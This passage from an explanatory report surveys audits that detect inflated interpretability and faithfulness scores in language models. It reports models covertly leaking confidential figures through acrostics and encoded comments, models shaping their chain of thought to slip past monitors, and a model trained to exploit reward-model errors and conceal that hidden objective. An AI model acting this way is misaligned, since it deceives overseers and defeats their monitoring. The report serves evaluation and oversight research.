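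Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI did not count two of these results as real improvements in openness, though readers could not have learned why from the scores alone. In one task, both models secretly passed on confidential financial figures. Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding them. It usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics and image captions. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower mainly because the monitor had missed two cases.

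#### Training prompts and grading

OpenAI states that it built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training was complete. It does not say this about the main monitorability tests. That suite dates from 2025, so similar prompts could have been in the training data. Astra's scores mostly fell when the monitor read its reasoning, so inflation is not the obvious concern here. But if the scores had risen, readers could not have ruled out training on similar prompts as the cause.

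OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Its other results suggest that avoiding such pressure is not enough to keep reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI tested how well models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's ability to do this increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

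Another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. Improvements to the base model and some changes in architecture also let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also reports, from its own pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

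A model with more control over its reasoning has more ways to satisfy a test of that reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, but still answered correctly. That chain of thought would score high on a test that measured only readability.

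## Which audits detect or resist inflated scores

Readers of the GPT-6 Astra card had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model was trained. An audit gives them more evidence by comparing a score with results that the training did not target. Auditors should assume that developers know every published test. Pres and colleagues count Lanham and colleagues' corruption tests and Hase and Potts's simulation test as measures of self-consistency, and suggest training on such measures to make chains of thought more faithful. A developer could therefore train on an auditor's test with good intentions.

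The table compares seven kinds of audit:

| Audit | Inflation it can detect | Once developers know of it | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Memorised items | Works while the items stay secret | New and old items are equally hard | Writing and checking items |
| A test of a different kind | Coaching and reallocation aimed at the first test | Fails if they train on it too | Both tests have the same target | Often a slower test |
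| Audit items mixed in and replaced | The same, as it develops | Works if replacements are hard to predict | Each new item has a baseline | A steady supply of items |
| Controls that ought to score badly | Scores that reward something other than a good explanation | Mostly still works | The control has nothing to explain | Low |
| Disclosure of similar training data | None directly, but it shows where to look | Depends on their candour | Searches find the resemblances | Computing and staff time |
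| Matched training | Advantages that come from test-like training | Still works | Retrained copies can stand in for the originals | Access to weights, and more training |
| Models with known reasons | Scores that do not track true causes | Fails if they train on the planted cases | Planted causes resemble natural ones | Building the models |

### New items of the same kind

The simplest audit uses new items written to the same pattern as the old ones, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study. The closest example for AI comes from a test of ability, GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems that developers used for years to advertise their models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a close copy, GSM1k, to find out how far the public problems had leaked into training.

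People wrote all the new problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps to solve and wrote another of about the same length. A second group solved the drafts without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers then dropped more to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

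Three checks tested whether a new copy of GSM8K was as hard as the original. Given four old problems and a new one, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. Interpretability researchers could easily use the last check by running old and new versions of a test on models that never trained on either.

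The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the inflated scores reflected considerable ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A copy like this shares every incidental feature of the original, so it cannot detect coaching on those features. In an interpretability test, the equivalent would be new questions with the same professor's opinion attached. Hase and Potts trained a Qwen model on dissuading cues, and it had apparently memorised its admissions. New questions exposed that model, but they would not expose one that had learned only to mention professors.

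### Tests of a different kind

Changing a test's format can reveal score inflation that new questions in the same format miss. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe training that resembled the tests. On MMLU, the newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones trained with the same computing power.

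MMLU normally lists four lettered answers and asks for a letter. The researchers also scored it by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this second method, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Two other sets of questions, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the second method, and the newer models had no clear lead on them. When the researchers rewrote those questions with lettered options, leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points appeared. The questions required the same knowledge in both formats, so the newer models were mostly better at answering lettered questions.

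This comparison is persuasive because only the format changed, and MMLU isn't meant to measure how well a model handles lettered options. Interpretability audits usually change more than the format. A test that cuts off a chain of thought measures something different from one that plants a mistake in it, so the low transfer ratios in Sun and colleagues' table were ambiguous. In Hase and Potts's experiment, the withheld cues were instead so similar to the trained cues that even a high ratio could have come from coaching.

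A second test also stops being an audit when developers train on it. Being slow to run does little to protect a test from this, since Sun and colleagues trained on the unlearning test even though it was the slowest they used.

### Items that change over time

Auditors can counter such training by replacing their test items. Koretz and Béguin propose this for school exams, with audit questions mixed into the routine paper. Computers can produce replacements with little effort. *GSM-Symbolic*, for example, turns arithmetic problems into templates that generate new questions. But Zhang and colleagues point out that new numbers in an old problem cover only a tiny part of the problems someone could write. A cue test that replaced Stanford with Oxford would have the same weakness, because a model coached on professor cues would pass all the new items.

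Replacement items therefore need to vary in kind, and auditors need a baseline for each new kind. Unlike exam boards, which can't retest last year's students as they were, auditors can keep a copy of the model from before the training and give new items to both versions at any time.

Even secret test items become less reliable with repeated use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how repeatedly querying the same held-out test can leak information to a model, even if no item enters the training data. If a developer tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest audit score, that score will be too high, as the highest of 50 noisy measurements usually is. An auditor can avoid this by scoring only the final version.

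Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's problems over the internet to test companies' models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems but withheld a few in case they did. They also committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. This limited how long the set could serve as a secret test but would eventually let other researchers inspect it.

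### Controls that ought to score badly

An auditor can sometimes detect inflation without a second test, by giving the existing test something that should fail and checking whether it does. In Hsia and colleagues' wrapped model, random words received a high comprehensiveness score, which was a clear sign of inflation. Hase and Potts's predictions from the answer alone revealed gains that did not come from the reasoning.

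*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used untrained networks as the control for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each number, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept.

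To score a latent, a language model reads passages where the latent is active and writes a short explanation. The language model is then given passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. For the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that such scores can distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

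A network with random weights still has some structure. The same word produces similar activations each time it appears, so a latent can respond to "left" and have an accurate explanation. When Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random representation each time, scores fell to around chance. The scores for random networks may therefore reflect correct descriptions of something simple. They are still a problem for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned, because a network that has learned nothing can score as well as a trained one.

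Another audit measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, most latents stayed tied to one word or a few. This measure distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the usual score did not. But a wide spread proves little on its own, because the control with constantly changing representations had the widest spread of all.

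Controls like these are easy to run and hard to game through training, because an untrained network stops being a control once someone trains it. However, a test can pass them and still give inflated scores. A model that has learned to name professors will easily beat random explanations on a test about professors. Random rankings could not have revealed inflated scores in Brocki and Chung's experiment either, because random rankings always score about zero there.

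### What disclosure can settle

Outsiders would know where to look for inflation if developers described the training data that resembled each test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a thorough check for such resemblance. It compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

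*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), by contrast, discloses that its 1,063 training prompts came from the same families of tasks as its evaluation. It also says that no record shows the two sets to be separate, except for five test claims kept out of training. This disclosure is also useful because it warns readers not to treat a high score as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

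A search for matching text can miss paraphrased test items, as happened in work that *BAITBENCH* cites. The overlap check on 1,535 tasks compared only the tasks, not the reference answers or private scoring rules. For an interpretability score, the scoring rules may matter most, because a model trained against a list of keywords can learn to use them even on questions very different from those in the test.

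Overlap is also a poor guide to score inflation. Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's exposure to GSM8K from the probability it assigned to the test problems. The correlation between this probability and the drop in score on new problems was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most inflated models, assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that the reward model used in its training passed on information about how to solve them. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few of the test problems, showed almost no inflation.

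For interpretability, developers would therefore need to disclose the kinds of perturbation, cue wording and grading rules they used in training, along with any matching items. Outsiders with the model's weights could partly check this disclosure, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the activations. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text weakens those traces, so finding none would not prove that no such training took place.

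### Matched training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid training aimed at a kind of test, and they don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to the high-altitude training that gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. Similarly, the researchers propose giving every model the same test-like training before comparing them.

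For multiple-choice tests, they trained each of the 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For arithmetic, they used about 600,000 problems. They then estimated the newer models' advantage with this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

Here C is the computing power used in the original training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same computing power.

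The researchers checked the method on a difference they had created themselves. They took the older models, gave some copies test-like training, and then gave all the copies the same further training. These are the estimated leads, in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after matched training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
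| Older models with test-like training over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after matched training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Matched training removed the lead that the researchers had created, which makes it more plausible that the newer models' lead had a similar cause. Among model families, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before matched training, but none of the three looked better than the others afterwards.

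The newer models may still have learned real skills from data like the 600,000 arithmetic problems, since practice on such problems can teach a model some arithmetic. On MMLU, though, the change of format shows that their lead came mostly from handling lettered options. The equal scores on GSM8K are consistent with the lead there being either real skill or an illusion.

GSM1k and matched training can also lead to different conclusions about the same model, and both can be correct. A model trained on thousands of similar problems may do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, because it can solve new problems of that type. Its lead over another model may still disappear when the other model gets the same training.

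#### Does it work for interpretability?

Developers usually train base models further before release, so it makes sense to ask how good each could become. But questions about transparency are usually about a particular finished model, and matched training would change that model.

Suppose model A's explanations mention 70% of the cues that sway its answers, and model B's mention 25%. An auditor trains copies of both models on the same examples of explanations that mention such cues, and both copies reach 85%. Model A's original lead probably came from similar training. But people use the released models, not the auditor's copies, and the released A still mentions far more cues than the released B. If those mentions are accurate, A's users are better informed.

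Extra training can also change a model's reasons for its answers, which was the objection to Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test. Even if an auditor confirms that the retrained model gives the same answers to ordinary questions, its reasons may differ.

Matched training is more useful for comparing methods, such as sparse and dense training, than for judging a finished model. It could also help with removal scores. Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing these scores across models because models react differently to missing words. Fine-tuning every model on masked text in the same way should reduce those differences, although the comparison would then apply to the retrained copies rather than the originals.

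A milder method is to describe the test in every model's prompt without changing the weights. In Hase and Potts's experiment, prompting produced less than a third of the gain from training, so this method would remove only part of the advantage of a model that had trained on the test.

### Models whose reasons are known

The audits so far compare one imperfect measure with another. If researchers build a model so that they already know how it reaches its outputs, they can check a score against that knowledge.

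#### Edited facts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by changing what a model treats as true. They made two versions of a model, one that treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

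The researchers gave both explanations to one version of the model and scored each with the same faithfulness test. The test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A test that scored explanations at random would get 0.5. These are the results for three kinds of question:

| Test | Simple facts, Qwen / Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen / Gemma | Several steps, Qwen / Gemma |
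|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Added mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

The filler-token test, which replaces the explanation with dots, performed best overall and was the only test reliably above chance on every task with both models. A fourth task used analogies about capital cities, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that its results are unreliable because the edits often failed.

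How finely a test measures also mattered. On simple facts, the filler-token test scored 0.83 with the Qwen model when it measured the change in confidence but only 0.50 when it recorded whether the answer changed. Simulatability scored about 0.5 throughout, probably because it also gave only yes-or-no results.

The filler-token test may have performed best because an explanation that agrees with the edited fact usually makes the model more confident in its answer. The test's score is the model's confidence with the explanation minus its confidence with the dots. The dots are much the same for both explanations, so the comparison mostly depends on which explanation raises confidence more. This is a sensible way to recognise a contradiction, but it may not help with natural explanations, which rarely contradict what the model has just been told.

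Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves to ensure that each mentioned the edited fact. Their method cannot evaluate cue tests, or any other test in which the model must write a new explanation after the input changes. They also studied models that had not been trained on these tests. A test that ranks explanations correctly for an ordinary model could stop doing so once training has taught the model to react to dots. A useful next step for experiments like Sun and colleagues' would be to repeat the edits on the trained model to see whether this has happened.

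#### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also give a model a known reason for its predictions by planting a shortcut in its training data. They might add an invented word to some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If adding or removing the word changes the trained model's prediction, the word is a cause of that prediction, and a good explanation should rank it among the most important words.

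Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, put the shortcut in the prompt. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and gave them to the model again with the hint "I think the answer is", followed by the right answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with problems the model had solved without help.

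Angdembay and colleagues then tried a test that removes one reasoning step at a time and measures the change in confidence. If the test worked, it would usually score unaided solutions higher than hinted ones. It ranked an unaided solution above a hinted one with probability 0.39 for a Llama model and 0.25 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem unaided can also fill in a missing step, so its answer doesn't change. Reasoning written to fit a hinted answer may no longer support that answer when a step is missing.

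These labels are uncertain. When the Llama model tried again without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems that had supposedly needed the hint, so chance probably explains many of the switches. The unaided solutions also came from easier problems, where a missing step would matter less. A benchmark with human labels gave a similar result of 0.35, but the labellers could only read the reasoning and may have been influenced by whether the answer was right.

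Even with these doubts, the finding suggests that using the step-removal test as a reward might train models to favour the wrong chains of thought. It is compatible with the good results for filler tokens, since both the tests and the planted reasons were different. It also shows that how valid a test appears depends on how researchers make the known cases.

The test cases that are easiest to produce may be the least realistic. Angdembay and colleagues also told models to justify a given answer, and trained detectors to recognise these justifications from the models' activations. The detectors did better than chance on such justifications in all seven models, though only slightly in some. But in the two models with human-labelled examples, they did no better than chance on those examples. Detectors trained on the hinted answers did transfer to them in some cases, though which training problems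 worked depended on the model.

#### The blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. They then tested whether other researchers could find it, instead of testing interpretability scores.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, which grade a model's responses during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five. The model became more likely to exploit those five too, along with new errors described only in its prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score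 highly, because a model that had learned only 47 habits would not have picked up the others. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify the objective and more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
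| 2 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. The organisers split it when one member found the answer in 90 minutes, so the first row describes the fastest individual and not a typical team.

A game like this comes closer to measuring transparency than any score does, because it tests whether people can find out why a model behaves as it does. Researchers could also use it to audit a score by training one copy of the model to raise its faithfulness score, leaving another copy alone, and giving the two copies to different teams. If the teams with the higher-scoring copy found the objective no sooner and no more often than the other teams, the higher score would not have helped them.

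The main obstacle to a fair comparison is the number of teams it would need. Two teams with the same access took 1.5 and 31 hours, which suggests that dozens would be necessary, and nobody can play twice with the same secret. The hidden objective was also unusually easy to find in one way, because all three successful teams found it through the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one set of training texts they received. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search by meaning could have found the same documents that the fastest team found with a sparse autoencoder. An objective that arose gradually from millions of unremarkable examples would leave no such documents to find.

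### A worked audit

Suppose a developer trains a model to name the cues that sway its answers. An auditor scores it before and after on the kind of cue used in training and on another kind that the developer has not seen. Each test has 1,000 items:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cues | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Withheld cues | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The gains differ by 0.22. If the four samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is:

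√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 1,000] ≈ 0.03

The difference is more than seven times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.28. The gain on withheld cues has an interval of about 0.04 to 0.12, so it probably isn't due to chance either. The transfer ratio is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, but plausible values run from 0.12 to 0.42.

The earlier calculation assumes that results are independent, which is generous. The standard error will usually be smaller if the auditor uses the same items before and after, but larger if many items are alike. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* notes the problem of similar items in its own results, where each set of 40 graded outputs came from only eight task templates. Suppose each of our tests uses 20 cues 50 times, with a correlation of 0.1 between items that share a cue.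 The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4, to 0.07. A difference of 0.22 would still be about three standard errors. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, so the auditor should repeat the training from several random starting points if possible.

The auditor can conclude that the training helped much more with the trained cues than with the withheld ones, and that a little of the gain carried over. The developer should not say that the model now names 80% of the cues that sway it, because the figure for withheld cues is 58%. But the auditor can't yet call the 22-point gap inflation. The withheld cues may be harder to learn to report, in which case even real, general progress would raise their score less. The equal starting scores don't rule this out, because two tests can start at the same score and still respond differently to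 the same improvement.

Rewording the trained cues would help explain the gap. The auditor could replace the Stanford professor's opinion with a remark from someone who has taught the subject for 30 years, after checking that the new remark sways the model about as often. If the score drops from 0.80 to around 0.58, the model has mostly learned to respond to particular words, which is coaching. If the score stays near 0.80, the model has become better at admitting the influence of expert opinion. The score would then be accurate for expert opinion and inflated only as a measure of how well the model reports influences in general.

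To tell inflation from a mismatch between the tests, the auditor needs to know how both scores change when a model improves in a way that favours neither test. The auditor can measure this by training another copy of the original model on varied, natural influences that resemble neither set of cues, as in *Would this change your answer?* If that copy gains about 0.20 on both tests, the scores normally rise together, and the first model's much smaller gain on withheld cues suggests inflation. If it gains 0.20 on the first model's training cues and 0.05 on the withheld ones, the ratio is 0.25, close to the audit's 0.27, and the difference between the tests would be enough to explain the gap.
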